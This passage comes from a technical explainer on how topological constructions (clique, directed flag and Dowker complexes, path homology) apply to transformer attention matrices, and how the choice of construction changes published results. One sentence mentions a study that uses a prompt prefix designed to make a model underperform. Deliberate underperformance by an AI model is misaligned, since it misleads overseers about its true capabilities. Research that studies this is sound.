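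The graph's b1 can still help a classifier, but perhaps by helping it count mutual links (pairs of tokens that attend strongly to each other) rather than loops. Kushnareva and colleagues (2021) combine b0 and b1 with the number of directed edges above each threshold. A mutual link has two directed edges but only one undirected edge, so for texts of equal length, the three counts together give the number of mutual links (plus the number of tokens that attend strongly to themselves, if the directed count includes those). At a threshold of .25, the example has six directed edges and five undirected ones because tokens 2 and 3 have a mutual link.

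### Three endless loops or one finite loop

With maximum weights, the first three edges of the example form the chain 1–2–3–4. The other three give different results in the two constructions:

| Filtration value | Edge that enters | b1 of the graph | b1 of the clique complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | 2–3 (completes the chain) | 0 | 0 |
| .55 | 1–4 | 1 | 1 |
| .75 | 2–4 | 2 | 0 |
| .80 | 1–3 | 3 | 0 |

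The graph therefore has three endless H1 bars, while the clique complex has only the bar from .55 to .75. Edge 2–4 ends that bar by completing the triangles 1–2–4 and 2–3–4, which together fill the square.

Edge 2–4 also creates a new loop, as it does in the graph, but that loop fills in at the same value where it appears. The same happens to the loop that edge 1–3 creates at .80. Programs leave out these loops because their bars have length zero. Bauer notes in *Ripser* (2019) that most births and deaths in this kind of computation cancel in this way.

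If no two edges have equal weights, a visible loop appears in the clique complex exactly when a new edge links two tokens that a path already connects but that have no neighbour in common. Edge 1–4 creates a loop because, when it enters, token 1 has an edge only to token 2, and token 4 only to token 3. An edge can end a loop only if its two tokens share neighbours that fall into separate groups. Edge 2–4 meets this condition because tokens 2 and 4 share the neighbours 1 and 3, which have no edge to each other at .75.

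The clique complex therefore depends on how the edges are arranged, while the barcode of a graph depends only on which weights are in the tree and which are not. Suppose we swap the weights of edges 1–4 and 2–4, so that 2–4 gets .45 and 1–4 gets .25. The graph's barcode stays the same. In the clique complex, edge 2–4 now enters at .55 and completes the triangle 2–3–4, so no loop appears. *TIPS* (2026), which studies token vectors instead of attention, notes that the edge weights of the minimum spanning tree are not enough to recover H1 in a Vietoris–Rips complex. Even the full list of edge weights is not enough, since the swap leaves that list unchanged but removes the loop.

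### What a filled triangle means

A clique at a given threshold is a set of tokens in which every pair has an edge of at least that weight. A filled triangle therefore adds no information beyond its three edges. An attention head computes one score for each ordered pair of tokens, so the matrix has no entry for a three-way interaction that we could use to decide whether to fill a triangle.

Under the maximum rule, different patterns of attention can produce triangles that look the same. In triangle 2–3–4, token 2 attends to both of the others, with weight .50 on token 3 and .25 on token 4. In triangle 1–2–4, the strong weights form a directed cycle, with .60 from token 1 to token 2, .25 from token 2 to token 4 and .45 from token 4 to token 1. No token there attends to both of the others with weight .25 or more. The clique complex fills in both triangles at .75.

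Large cliques can form only at low weights because attention is limited. Under the maximum rule, a clique of k tokens has k(k − 1)/2 edges, each of which uses up at least the threshold weight t from some token's row. The k rows contain a total attention of k, so

t ≤ 2 / (k − 1)

Eleven tokens, for example, cannot form a clique whose edges all have weights above .20. With a causal mask, the limit for a clique of k tokens is half as high, 1/(k − 1), because the last token has to attend to all the others.

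In a clique complex, an unfilled loop needs at least four tokens and a cavity needs at least six. A bare graph can't have cavities. The smallest cavity forms from three pairs of tokens in which each token has an edge to every token except its own partner. The resulting 12 edges and eight filled triangles enclose a hollow space, like the surface of an octahedron.

### Why most studies stop at H1

A complex in which every pair of n tokens has an edge contains a simplex for every subset of tokens. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020), the paper that describes Ripser++, gives the maximum number of p-simplices as the number of ways to choose p + 1 points out of n:

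| Tokens | Edges | Triangles | Tetrahedra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 128 | 8,128 | 341,376 | 10,668,000 |
| 512 | 130,816 | 22,238,720 | 2,829,877,120 |

These numbers are for one attention head. The 144 heads of BERT-base have about 49 million triangles between them for a single 128-token text.

A program needs the simplices one dimension higher to find out when holes of a given dimension fill in. H1 requires triangles and H2 requires tetrahedra, and at 128 tokens there are about 31 times as many tetrahedra as triangles. The standard algorithm stores the simplices as columns of a matrix and simplifies the columns one by one. By Bauer's formulas, it would process 349,504 columns to compute the bars up to H1 for 128 tokens, and 11,017,504 to include H2. Ripser reorganises the calculation to reduce these counts to 8,129 for H1 and 341,504 with H2 included, which is still a 42-fold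 increase.

Ripser computes only H0 and H1 unless the user raises the maximum dimension, which defaults to 1 in both the C++ program (Debian's *ripser.cpp*) and the Python version (scikit-tda's *ripser.ripser*). Scikit-tda's *Ripser demonstration* warns that computing anything above H1 is very slow in practice. A paper may therefore report no cavities, which are H2 features, because nobody computed them.

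The computation needed for H1 is already a problem for long texts. Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Vulnerability*, give it as a reason for studying only small models, and note that it grows with the cube of the text length, as the number of triangles does. Even *HalluZig*, which fills in no triangles, gives the computation needed for persistent homology on long texts as its main limitation.

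A program can also stop adding simplices too early. If it adds triangles but no tetrahedra, H1 is still correct, but cavities never fill in, just as loops never fill in in a bare graph. A 128-token text would end up with 333,375 H2 bars that never end.

This may affect the H2 results of Perez and Reinauer. They describe MultiDim as adding a triangle whenever its three edges are present, and don't mention adding tetrahedra. They also compute H2 bars and give them to their classifier. If they left out the tetrahedra, those bars mostly reflect how many triangles have formed, and at what values.

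### Different loop counts in one paper

The 2021 paper by Kushnareva and colleagues counts b0 and b1 at fixed thresholds in the bare graph but computes its barcodes from the clique complex. Its appendix explains both constructions, but a reader of the main text could easily assume that b1 and the H1 bars describe the same loops.

The study also counts simple directed cycles, which are routes that follow the direction of attention and return to their starting point without repeating any other token. Two tokens that attend to each other already form such a cycle. In the four-token example, the possible meanings of "number of cycles" give these results:

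| Quantity | Weights of at least .45 | Weights of at least .25 | Weights of at least .20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 of the graph | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b1 of the clique complex | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple cycles, ignoring direction | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Simple directed cycles | 1 | 3 | 9 |

All four counts agree at .45, where the only cycle is the square. At .20, they range from zero to nine. The graph's b1 is lower than the number of simple cycles because it counts only independent loops.

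As the threshold falls, the graph's b1 never decreases, because adding edges can't remove a loop. A finding that a head has more loops at low thresholds therefore follows from the construction if the loops are counted in the graph. In the clique complex, b1 can rise or fall, and it reaches zero once every pair of tokens has an edge.

The word "cycles" is equally ambiguous in the paper by Ruscio and colleagues, who use it for the b1 values they computed with Ripser. Their result of zero for Llama means that every loop was filled, not that the attention graph had no cycles. With 26 tokens and an edge between every pair, the graph's b1 would be 300.

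### How to tell which construction a paper used

The name of the software sometimes shows whether a paper used a graph or a clique complex. Ubuntu's manual page for Ripser describes it as a program for flag complexes only, and flag complex is another name for clique complex. H1 bars from Ripser or Ripser++ therefore always include the effect of filled triangles. The names Vietoris–Rips and Whitney complex refer to the same construction. The name of a general library is less informative. Perez and Reinauer, for example, used GUDHI to turn the barcodes of both constructions into images. With such a library, one has to check whether the code adds triangles to the complex before it computes the barcode.

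Code that calculates b1 from the numbers of edges, vertices and components works on a graph without filled triangles. The 2020 workshop paper by Kushnareva and colleagues uses this method.

If a paper doesn't describe its method clearly, the results can help:

- H1 bars that end at different values come from a clique complex. If they all run to infinity or to the same cut-off, such as 1.0, the paper probably used a graph.
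- A curve of b1 that rises and then falls as edges enter comes from a clique complex. For a graph with n tokens, the curve climbs to (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 when every pair has an edge.
- The feature list may only make sense for one construction. The 2021 paper includes the death time of the longest finite bar, and a bare graph has no finite H1 bars.

Tsai and colleagues clearly use the clique complex. They define a Vietoris–Rips filtration, explain that triangles end loops, and plot b1 curves with a peak. They are less clear about which tokens the loops connect. They compare ordinary prompts with prompts that start with a prefix designed to make the model underperform. With the prefix, many loops appear at a filtration value of about .01 and fill in by about .016.

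Those values are surprisingly low. Tsai and colleagues rescale the attention weights so that the largest in each matrix is 1, and they define distance as one minus attention. A loop that appears at .01 would need at least four links, each with a weight of about 99% of the maximum when averaged over its two directions. But their step-by-step description of the pipeline leaves out the subtraction from one. If the code also leaves it out, the weakest links enter first, and the loops connect tokens with almost no attention between them.

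The choice of program also matters for causally masked matrices, which have their weights below the diagonal. Unlike *giotto ph*, the C++ version of Ripser reads the entries below the diagonal of a full distance matrix. Whether Ruscio and colleagues analysed the empty half of Llama's matrices, as suspected earlier, therefore depends on which version they ran. If they ran the C++ version, the missing loops would be a real property of the clique complex.

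## Keeping the direction of attention

None of the complexes so far records the direction of attention, so the clique complex filled in the directed cycle among tokens 1, 2 and 4 like any other triangle. To keep the direction, a researcher can skip symmetrisation and build the complex from directed edges. An edge i→j then means that token i attends to token j, and it enters at 1 − w_ij. The directed and undirected complexes can differ for BERT, but they are identical under a causal mask.

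### The directed flag complex

A simplex of the directed flag complex is an ordered list of different tokens in which every earlier token has an edge to every later one. The list (a, b, c) is a triangle if the edges a→b, a→c and b→c are present. The faces of a simplex are the lists you get by deleting tokens and keeping the rest in order. As in the clique complex, a simplex enters the filtration when the last of its edges does.

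Three tokens that attend in a circle, a→b→c→a, don't form a filled triangle. A filled triangle needs one token with edges to both of the others, but each token in the circle has only one outgoing edge. The circle therefore stays hollow unless other edges help fill it.

Two tokens that attend to each other form a loop, because the lists (a, b) and (b, a) are different edges with the same two endpoints. A triangle needs three tokens, so this loop is also hollow when only these two are present. A third token can fill it by attending to both tokens or by receiving attention from both.

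The directed flag complex came into use in neuroscience, where a map of neurons and their connections is naturally a directed graph. The Blue Brain Project built digital reconstructions of brain tissue. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) credits a 2017 study by Reimann and colleagues with using directed complexes to reveal high-dimensional organisation in cortical microcircuits. One reconstruction, a column of rat cortex, had about 30,000 neurons and 8 million directed connections. Its complex had some 70 million triangles and tetrahedra, and computing its full homology was infeasible.

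*Computing persistent homology of directed flag complexes* (Lütgehetmann, Govc and colleagues, 2019) presented Flagser, a program for complexes of this size. Flagser builds on Ripser and can construct the rat complex on a laptop in under 30 seconds. Approximating the homology still takes a few hours on a computing cluster.

Perez and Reinauer applied the idea to attention matrices. Their "Directed" filtration uses the same rule, adding a triangle when its three edges are present and don't form a directed cycle. It took so long to compute that they tried it only on CoLA, whose sentences are short.

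### The four-token matrix with directed edges

The twelve weights off the diagonal of the unmasked matrix now give twelve edges. The first eight determine all the loops:

| Filtration value | Edge that enters | Ordered triangles that enter | b1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .40 | 1→2 | – | 0 |
| .45 | 3→4 | – | 0 |
| .50 | 2→3 | – | 0 |
| .55 | 4→1 | – | 1 |
| .70 | 3→2 | – | 2 |
| .75 | 2→4 | (2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 4) | 1 |
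| .76 | 4→3 | (2, 4, 3) | 1 |
| .79 | 4→2 | (4, 1, 2), (3, 4, 2), (4, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 2) | 0 |

The main loop appears at .55, when the edge 4→1 completes the circuit 1→2→3→4→1. At .70, the edge 3→2 enters, which is weaker than 2→3, and the two edges form a second loop. That loop fills in at .75, when the edge 2→4 enters and tokens 2 and 3 both have edges to token 4. This creates the triangles (2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 4), which share the edges 2→4 and 3→4. When we combine the triangles' outlines, the shared edges cancel, leaving 2→3 and 3→2, the edges of the second loop.

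In the clique complex, the link between tokens 2 and 4 filled the whole main loop at .75. Here it fills only the half of the square that contains token 3. The other half, 1→2→4→1, is a directed circle and stays hollow until .79. At .79, the edge 4→2 completes the triangle (4, 1, 2), whose first token attends to both others. This triangle contains 4→2 where the circle contains 2→4, so filling the circle also requires filling the mutual pair 2 and 4. The triangles (3, 2, 4) and (3, 4, 2) together fill the pair, and the second also enters at .79.

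The directed flag complex therefore has two H1 bars, from .55 to .79 and from .70 to .75. The other four edges add no bars, because each completes a triangle as soon as it enters. The H0 bars are the same as under the maximum rule, since two components merge when the first edge between them arrives, whichever way it points.

Cavities also need fewer tokens here than in the clique complex, where they take at least six. At .79, all six orderings of tokens 2, 3 and 4 are triangles, and together they enclose two cavities.

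Directed edges can also show patterns that symmetrising hides. In AlMarri's three-token example, each token shifts ε of its attention so that attention circulates but the mean weights stay the same. With ε = .2, three edges of weight .533 form a hollow circle at filtration value .467 (one minus the weight), and the reverse edges, of weight .133, fill it at .867. This gives the directed flag complex an H1 bar of length .40, or 2ε. The maximum rule would fill the triangle as soon as its edges appeared.

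Reversing every edge turns each simplex (a, b, c) into (c, b, a) and leaves the barcode unchanged, so it does no harm that Kushnareva and colleagues draw their edges in the opposite direction, from the token that receives attention to the token that gives it. That direction follows the flow of information, which runs forward through a text even though attention points back, as *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) puts it.

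An H1 bar in the directed flag complex also doesn't prove that there is a directed cycle. Suppose tokens a and b both attend to c and d, and there are no other edges. The four edges form a hollow square, but the arrows don't lead around it because c and d have no outgoing edges.

### Why direction adds nothing under a causal mask

Under a causal mask, if we leave out self-attention, every edge of positive weight runs from a later token to an earlier one. Each pair of tokens therefore has at most one edge, and the graph has no directed cycles.

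At any stage of the filtration, a set of tokens that are all linked to one another has exactly one valid ordering as a simplex of the directed flag complex. That ordering runs from the latest token to the earliest, so that each token has an edge to all those after it in the list. Any other ordering would place some token before a later one, which would require an edge that the mask forbids.

This matches the simplices of the clique complex one to one with those of the directed flag complex. Deleting a token leaves the others in the right order, so faces match too. The filtration values also agree, because one weight in each pair is zero and the maximum is simply the other. At every value below 1, the directed flag complex is thus the clique complex built from maximum weights, with the same barcode in every dimension. (Some programs add the masked pairs as edges of weight zero at 1. All pairs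 already have an edge by then, so this changes no H0 or H1 bar in a text of three or more tokens.)

The argument is a special case of a remark by Lütgehetmann and colleagues that any simplicial complex becomes an ordered one once its vertices have a fixed order. With a causal mask, the vertices are tokens, and their order in the text is fixed.

In the masked four-token matrix, the six edges from strongest to weakest are 3→2, 2→1, 4→1, 4→3, 4→2 and 3→1. The edge 4→3 creates a loop at .76, which fills in at .79 when 4→2 completes the triangles (4, 3, 2) and (4, 2, 1). The maximum rule gives the same bar.

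Running Flagser on the attention matrices of a text-generating model therefore gives no more information than running Ripser on the symmetrised matrices. For the same reason, Bazarova and colleagues lose nothing in TOHA by treating lower triangular matrices as undirected graphs. Neither the directed nor the undirected barcode records the order of the tokens.

#### Counts of directed cycles

The mask also affects simpler features of the directed graph. At each threshold, Kushnareva and colleagues count the edges, the simple directed cycles and the strongly connected components. A strongly connected component is a maximal group of tokens in which a path of arrows leads from any token to any other. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* computes features of both directed and undirected graphs the same way.

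These counts can vary in BERT. In the unmasked four-token matrix, each token is its own strongly connected component at a threshold of .50. At .45, the edge 4→1 closes the circuit, and all four tokens form a single component.

Under a causal mask, the attention graph has no directed cycles between different tokens, and every token is its own strongly connected component. If the software keeps self-attention, it may count each token that attends strongly to itself as a cycle of length one. The count then describes only the diagonal of the matrix, not circulation between tokens.

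In a text-generating model, the directed graph without self-attention has exactly as many edges as the undirected one, and b1 equals the number of edges minus the number of tokens plus b0. Kushnareva and colleagues use five counts with BERT (b0, b1, edges, strongly connected components and directed cycles). For texts of equal length in a text-generating model, only b0 and the number of edges are independent at each threshold, so the other three counts are redundant.

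### What a loop means in a text-generating model

Under a causal mask, attention between different tokens always points backward through the text, so a loop in the undirected graph is never a directed cycle. Going all the way around the loop requires following some arrows and moving against others. Every loop therefore consists of at least two separate directed paths that meet at their ends.

Four tokens can form a square in three ways, and each gives a different arrangement:

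| Square | Edges | What the tokens do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2–3–4 | 4→1 and 4→3→2→1 | Token 4 reaches token 1 directly and through two others |
| 1–2–4–3 | 4→2→1 and 4→3→1 | Token 4 reaches token 1 through token 2 and through token 3 |
| 1–3–2–4 | 3→1, 3→2, 4→1 and 4→2 | Tokens 3 and 4 both attend to tokens 1 and 2 |

The loop in the masked example is the square 1–2–3–4. Longer loops follow the same principle but have more turning points or more intermediate stops.

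This matters for how we read *HalluZig*, which tracks loops from layer to layer. *HalluZig* suggests that a loop might be a stable structure that reinforces a coherent concept or a flawed, circular path of reasoning, and hypothesizes that the two differ in how long they persist. Factual statements should produce loops of strong attention that last through many layers, as the model consolidates a concept. Hallucinations may instead produce many short-lived, unstable loops, which the paper describes as signs of "spurious thought loops".

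The circular interpretation doesn't fit the graphs. The models generate text, and the paper's own illustration of an attention matrix is lower triangular. In such a matrix, no route of attention leaves a token and returns to it, in any layer. The generated text can contain a circular argument, for instance when a claim is supported by an earlier restatement of it. But that circle is in the meaning of the text, and the attention would still run from later tokens to earlier ones.

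*HalluZig* also leaves its triangles unfilled, so most of its loops may be ordinary. Token 3 forms a loop with tokens 1 and 2 if it attends to both and token 2 attends to token 1. If every other token in a layer has an edge to a sink at the start of the text, any further edge i→j creates a loop, because token i reaches the sink both directly and through token j. The number of independent loops in that layer equals the number of edges that don't touch the sink.

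The hypothesis's claim about persistence does not depend on circularity. A faithful answer may keep the same sets of alternative routes through many layers, while a hallucinated one keeps changing them. The detection results are compatible with this, since the classifier can often tell the two kinds of answer apart from their loop bars. They are weaker evidence that hallucinations have many short-lived loops, because *HalluZig* discards bars shorter than five layers before classification, which removes the loops that best fit that description. A direct test would compare the number of short bars in factual and hallucinated answers of equal length.

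*Attention Sinks Play Topologically Important Roles in Current LLM Architecture*, an undated blog post about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gives a similar caution. It averages the distances in each direction to make them symmetric, and notes that a loop involving the sink is therefore "a structural closure rather than a causal flow". The same is true of every loop under a causal mask.

### Dowker complexes

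Dowker complexes, named after a 1952 theorem by C. H. Dowker, are an alternative to the directed flag complex for asymmetric matrices. They group tokens by what they attend to. At a threshold t, a set of tokens forms a simplex if they all give an attention weight of at least t to the same token. The tokens in the set need not attend to one another.

Each column of the attention matrix gives one simplex, made up of all the tokens whose weights in that column reach the threshold. The complex consists of these simplices and their faces. Chowdhury and Mémoli (2016) call it the sink complex in *A functorial Dowker theorem and persistent homology of asymmetric networks*. They also define a source complex, which uses rows instead, so tokens form a simplex if some token attends to all of them. The two complexes can differ, but they prove that the barcodes are always equal.

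They prefer Dowker complexes because the Vietoris–Rips complex ignores asymmetry. Its definition, applied directly to an asymmetric table of distances, amounts to the minimum rule, which leaves no edges below 1 under a causal mask. A Dowker complex needs no such rule and still works under the mask.

The diagonal values must also be chosen. In many networks, the distance from each point to itself is zero, which here means treating every token as if it gave itself full attention. Any edge i→j then also gives a Dowker edge between i and j, because both tokens count as attending to j. As a result, the components, and therefore the H0 bars, are the same as under the maximum rule.

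With the zero diagonal, the unmasked four-token matrix gives one H1 bar, from .55 to .79. At .70, token 3 joins token 1 in attending to token 2, so tokens 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle. At .75, token 2 joins token 3 in attending to token 4, so tokens 2, 3 and 4 form another. These two triangles leave the loop open. It fills in at .79, when token 4's weight on token 2 reaches the threshold and column 2 contains all four tokens.

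Using the actual self-attention weights instead would move the bar to .79–.90. It would also change the H0 bars, since each token would enter only when it first attended to something strongly enough. A study using Dowker complexes would therefore have to state how it treated the diagonal.

### Path homology

Path homology keeps direction without building a simplicial complex. It starts from the paths that follow the arrows of a directed graph. Grigor'yan, Lin, Muranov and Yau introduced it in 2012, and *Persistent Path Homology of Directed Networks* (Chowdhury and Mémoli, 2017) extended it to filtrations.

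Two-step routes determine which loops are filled. The outline of a route a→b→c consists of its two steps and the shortcut a→c. If the shortcut is an edge of the graph, the route fills the triangle, as in the directed flag complex. If the shortcut is missing, the route fills nothing by itself, but together with a second route a→d→c it fills the square between them, because the shortcut cancels when we combine the two outlines.

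When edges run both ways between tokens a and b, the route a→b→a fills the loop they form, because its shortcut goes from a to itself and the theory counts that as zero. A directed cycle of three tokens stays hollow until other edges fill it, because none of its two-step routes has a shortcut or a partner.

In the unmasked four-token matrix, the main loop again appears at .55. The mutual pair of tokens 2 and 3 produces no bar. At .76, the edge 4→3 creates a second two-step route from token 4 to token 2. The two routes, 4→3→2 and 4→1→2, fill the square between them, and since the mutual pairs are already filled, the main loop disappears.

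| Construction | H1 bars, no mask | H1 bars, causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| Clique complex, maximum rule | .55 to .75 | .76 to .79 |
| Directed flag complex | .55 to .79 and .70 to .75 | .76 to .79 |
| Dowker complex, zero diagonal | .55 to .79 | .76 to .79 |
| Path homology | .55 to .76 | .76 to .79 |

Chowdhury and Mémoli conjecture that Dowker complexes and path homology give the same H1 bars for any network of three nodes. They also note that the bars can differ with as few as four nodes, and the bars for the unmasked matrix do differ.

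The noise guarantees are similar to those for ordinary barcodes. Chowdhury and Mémoli prove stability for Dowker complexes and, in their 2017 paper, for path homology. *Stability of persistent path homology of path complexes* (2026) derives the path homology result from a more general theorem. Software is less of an obstacle than it was because *An efficient algorithm for 1-dimensional (persistent) path homology* (Dey, Li and Wang, 2020) gives a faster way to compute the H1 bars.

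### What the alternatives add under a causal mask

Under the mask used in text-generating models, the directed flag complex always matches the clique complex, so direction makes no difference to it. Dowker complexes and path homology can still differ from the clique complex, but the masked column of the table doesn't show this because the example has the wrong kind of loop.

The clique complex and the directed flag complex leave all three of the squares described earlier hollow. Path homology fills 1–2–4–3, because token 4 reaches token 1 in two steps through either token 2 or token 3. The Dowker complex fills 1–3–2–4, because tokens 3 and 4 both attend to tokens 1 and 2 and so form a triangle with each of them. Neither method fills 1–2–3–4, which is the square that the masked matrix contains. Chowdhury and Mémoli use the other two squares as their minimal example of a pair that path homology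 can distinguish and the directed flag complex cannot. In systems biology, these two are known as the bi-parallel and bi-fan motifs.

A Dowker barcode could thus help a researcher who wants to ignore loops that arise only because two tokens share their targets. Path homology would suit one who treats two equally short routes between the same tokens as equivalent. Neither would detect circular attention, because the causal mask prevents it. Chowdhury and Mémoli write that H1 bars in a Dowker barcode may suggest directed cycles in the data, but that inference fails under a causal mask. The squares 1–2–3–4 and 1–2–4–3 both give Dowker loops without any directed cycle.

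An attention sink limits both methods about as much as it limits the clique complex. Suppose every token gives at least a share λ of its attention to the first token. By filtration value 1 − λ, all tokens form a single Dowker simplex because they all attend strongly enough to the first token, so no loop survives beyond that value. With the zero diagonal, no loop can appear before λ, for the same reason as in the clique complex. Dowker H1 bars therefore have the same maximum length as before, 1 − 2λ.

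Using the actual diagonal makes the effect of a strong sink more extreme. If every token gives the sink more than half of its attention, each token enters the Dowker complex when it joins the sink's simplex. The barcode is then a single infinite bar, regardless of the text. With a zero diagonal, the barcode still has H0 bars that record how much attention each token gives the sink.

The limit for path homology follows from comparing it with the clique complex. Under a causal mask the two have the same edges, and path homology fills every triangle that the clique complex fills. It also fills some squares, so it never has more loops than the clique complex at the same filtration value. A sink makes such squares more common. If token a attends to b and c, and both attend to the sink, path homology fills the square formed by the two routes from a to the sink, even before the edge from a to the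 sink enters the filtration.

Ruscio and colleagues report that Llama's start token typically receives 30–40% of the attention. Under either method, this limits loops to a length of .40 (at 30%) or .20 (at 40%), so you still have to decide whether to keep the sink even if you switch to a directed construction.

### Uses in current research

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply Dowker complexes or path homology to attention matrices. The closest use of Dowker complexes on a transformer is in *Exploring Dowker Homology for Sentence Similarity* (Huber and Opitz, 2026), which works with token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The paper treats the embeddings of two sentences as two clouds of points, and connects two points of one cloud with an edge when some point of the other cloud is close to both. If the sentences are similar, the clouds should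 overlap and components should appear early.

Huber and Opitz tested ten models on pairs of sentences that humans had rated for similarity. The H0 bars predicted the ratings, but a regression trained on them never beat the best of four simple ways to summarise each sentence as one vector. They found hardly any loops in preliminary tests. The study used distances between embeddings, which are the same in both directions, so it doesn't show whether Dowker complexes would make good use of the asymmetry in attention.

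Even in a network whose connections all run one way, as they do under a causal mask, the direction of edges can carry information if the edges measure something other than the wiring. Bleher builds directed complexes from the neurons of small feedforward networks that sort points in a plane into four quadrants. To define the edges, Bleher changes the input so as to suppress one group of neurons and tests whether another neuron's activity also changes. This dependence can hold in both directions, and in one network whose weights Bleher set by hand, the strongest edges do run both ways between neurons in different layers.

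The trained networks had complexes with up to 365 simplices, compared with at most 23 for the handcrafted ones. The larger size isn't clear evidence of learned structure. Bleher also built complexes from networks with random weights, and for one of the two architectures, five of twelve untrained complexes were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant.

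## How much published results change with the construction

Researchers have combined the choices above in many ways. In the table, "not needed" means either that a causal mask leaves only one nonzero weight per pair or that the points aren't tokens.

| Study | Points | Symmetrisation | Edge value | Complex and dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kushnareva and colleagues, 2021 | first 128 tokens, apparently with special tokens; padding not stated | maximum | 1 − w for barcodes; fixed thresholds for counts | clique complex for H0 and H1 bars; undirected and directed graphs for counts |
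| *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, 2022 | all tokens, with [CLS] and [SEP]; padding not stated | maximum | as above | as above |
| Perez and Reinauer, 2022 | [SEP] kept; padding not stated | maximum, minimum, mean, product or none | 1 − w | graph (H0, H1); with triangles or directed (H0 to H2) |
| Snopov and Golubinsky, 2024 | code samples under 150 tokens; special tokens not stated | maximum | w itself, as written | complex not stated; H0, H1 |
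| Bazarova and colleagues, 2025 | prompt tokens merged into one point | not needed | 1 − w | Vietoris–Rips; H0 |
| Ruscio and colleagues, 2025 | start token kept | not stated | 1 − w | clique complex; H0, H1 |
| *HalluZig*, 2026 | special tokens not stated | not needed | top 10% of each layer's averaged weights | graph, linked across layers; H1 |
| Mason and Anand, 2026 | attention heads | not needed | Euclidean distance between heads | Vietoris–Rips; H0, H1 |
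| AlMarri, 2026 | padding removed, [CLS] and [SEP] kept | mean | 1 − w | graph; H0 |

The 2023 code for the speech model HuBERT also uses the maximum rule, with short stretches of audio in place of words.

The second study took its method from the first but applied it to different tasks. No two studies in the table use the same texts, model and classifier while differing in just one choice, so a difference between their scores can't show what any single choice does.

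Results on CoLA, the collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, show how misleading such a comparison can be. Two of the studies trained classifiers on H0 features alone and tested them on the part of CoLA drawn from different linguistic sources than the training data. Both report the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

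| Study | Rule | H0 features per head | Topological classifier | BERT itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Acceptability Judgements* | maximum | mean bar length | .542 | .536 |
| AlMarri | mean | ten summaries | .438 | .545 |

Most of the maximum rule's .10 lead over the mean probably comes from other differences between the studies. When Perez and Reinauer tried both rules on CoLA with the same classifier, the mean did slightly better. AlMarri fine-tuned BERT for only one epoch (one pass through the training data), removed duplicate sentences, and used a classifier with fixed settings on ten times as many features. AlMarri also warns against comparing the scores directly with earlier ones.

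Scores for hallucination detectors have the same problem. On summaries by Llama-2-7b from the RAGTruth dataset, *HalluZig* reports a ROC AUC of .73 and Bazarova and colleagues report .56. But *HalluZig* trains its classifier on the full training split, while the other method uses about a hundred labelled responses. Even LLM-Check, a baseline in both papers, scores .54 in one and .49 in the other.

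### Comparing constructions on the same task

The most direct comparison of constructions is the one by Perez and Reinauer from 2022. It covers only BERT-base, on four tasks: CoLA, film reviews from IMDB, text-message spam, and short excerpts from film reviews (SST2). They fine-tuned BERT for 4, 10 or 20 epochs, froze it, turned the barcode of each head into small images, and trained a convolutional network on the images. They computed each result five times. The Matthews correlations on CoLA were:

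| Construction | 4 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT itself | .518 | .561 | .591 |
| Graph, maximum | .539 | .585 | .591 |
| Graph, minimum | .548 | .579 | .579 |
| Graph, mean | .546 | .586 | .595 |
| Graph, product | .524 | .552 | .576 |
| With triangles, maximum | .552 | .591 | .593 |
| Directed | .532 | .577 | .583 |

After 4 epochs of fine-tuning, the six constructions' scores differ by at most .028. Their accuracies range from 80.7% to 81.5%, a difference of about eight sentences in a test set of 1,043. Fine-tuning for 20 epochs instead of 4 makes a larger difference, raising the maximum rule's score by .052.

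Perez and Reinauer report that accuracy on CoLA varies by about 0.3 points between runs, but the noise appears to be larger. They give one set of scores for a classifier tuned on CoLA and another for classifiers tuned on each task. The CoLA scores in both sets should come from the same experiment, yet the maximum rule after 4 epochs scores .539 with 81.2% accuracy in one set and .533 with 80.1% in the other. The minimum rule scores .548 and .538. Differences of .01 between rules are therefore too small to interpret.

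Repeated runs also don't measure the uncertainty from the choice of test sentences. AlMarri estimated this for BERT itself by resampling 497 CoLA sentences and found a 95% interval from .464 to .623. Two rules applied to the same attention matrices should lead to the same prediction for most sentences, so the uncertainty in the difference between them is smaller than this interval suggests. How much smaller depends on how often their predictions differ, which Perez and Reinauer don't report.

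The product has the lowest topological score in all three columns, which may reflect a small real disadvantage. The columns share the same test sentences, so this is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would give.

### Where the rule did matter

Perez and Reinauer conclude that the choice of symmetrisation rule "is not crucial" for the performance of their classifier. That fits CoLA, spam and SST2. On spam, accuracy after 4 epochs was at least 99.5% under every rule, and on SST2 the Matthews correlations ranged from .783 for the product to .813 for the minimum. IMDB is different:

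| Construction | CoLA-tuned: 4, 10, 20 epochs | IMDB-tuned: 4, 10, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, maximum | .776, .809, .818 | .795, .793, .817 |
| Graph, minimum | .591, .801, .828 | .775, .818, .810 |
| Graph, mean | .769, .805, .813 | .805, .805, .810 |
| Graph, product | .130, .120, .310 | .571, .552, .721 |
| With triangles, maximum | .795, .809, .818 | .781, .788, .801 |

Here "tuned" refers to the network's design and training settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Perez and Reinauer chose these settings by running a search on one task, then trained the network from scratch on each dataset.

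With the CoLA-tuned network and 4 epochs, the product rule gives an accuracy of 54.2%, slightly below the roughly 55% that calling every review positive would give. Tuning on IMDB raises the product rule's correlation from .130 to .571, so its images contain usable information, but the maximum rule's correlation is still much higher, at .795. The minimum rule also has one low correlation, .591, which rises to .775 after tuning on IMDB.

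On these tasks, the maximum and the mean seem to have been interchangeable, the minimum usually performed just as well, and the product was a poor choice for long texts.

#### Why the product failed on IMDB

Nobody has tested the reasons, so this explanation is inferred from the published settings. IMDB has by far the longest texts, averaging 88 tokens against 11 for CoLA, 13 for SST2 and 25 for spam. At that length, as noted earlier, most edges weighted by the product enter the filtration very close to 1, but the images cover the same fixed range for every rule and text length.

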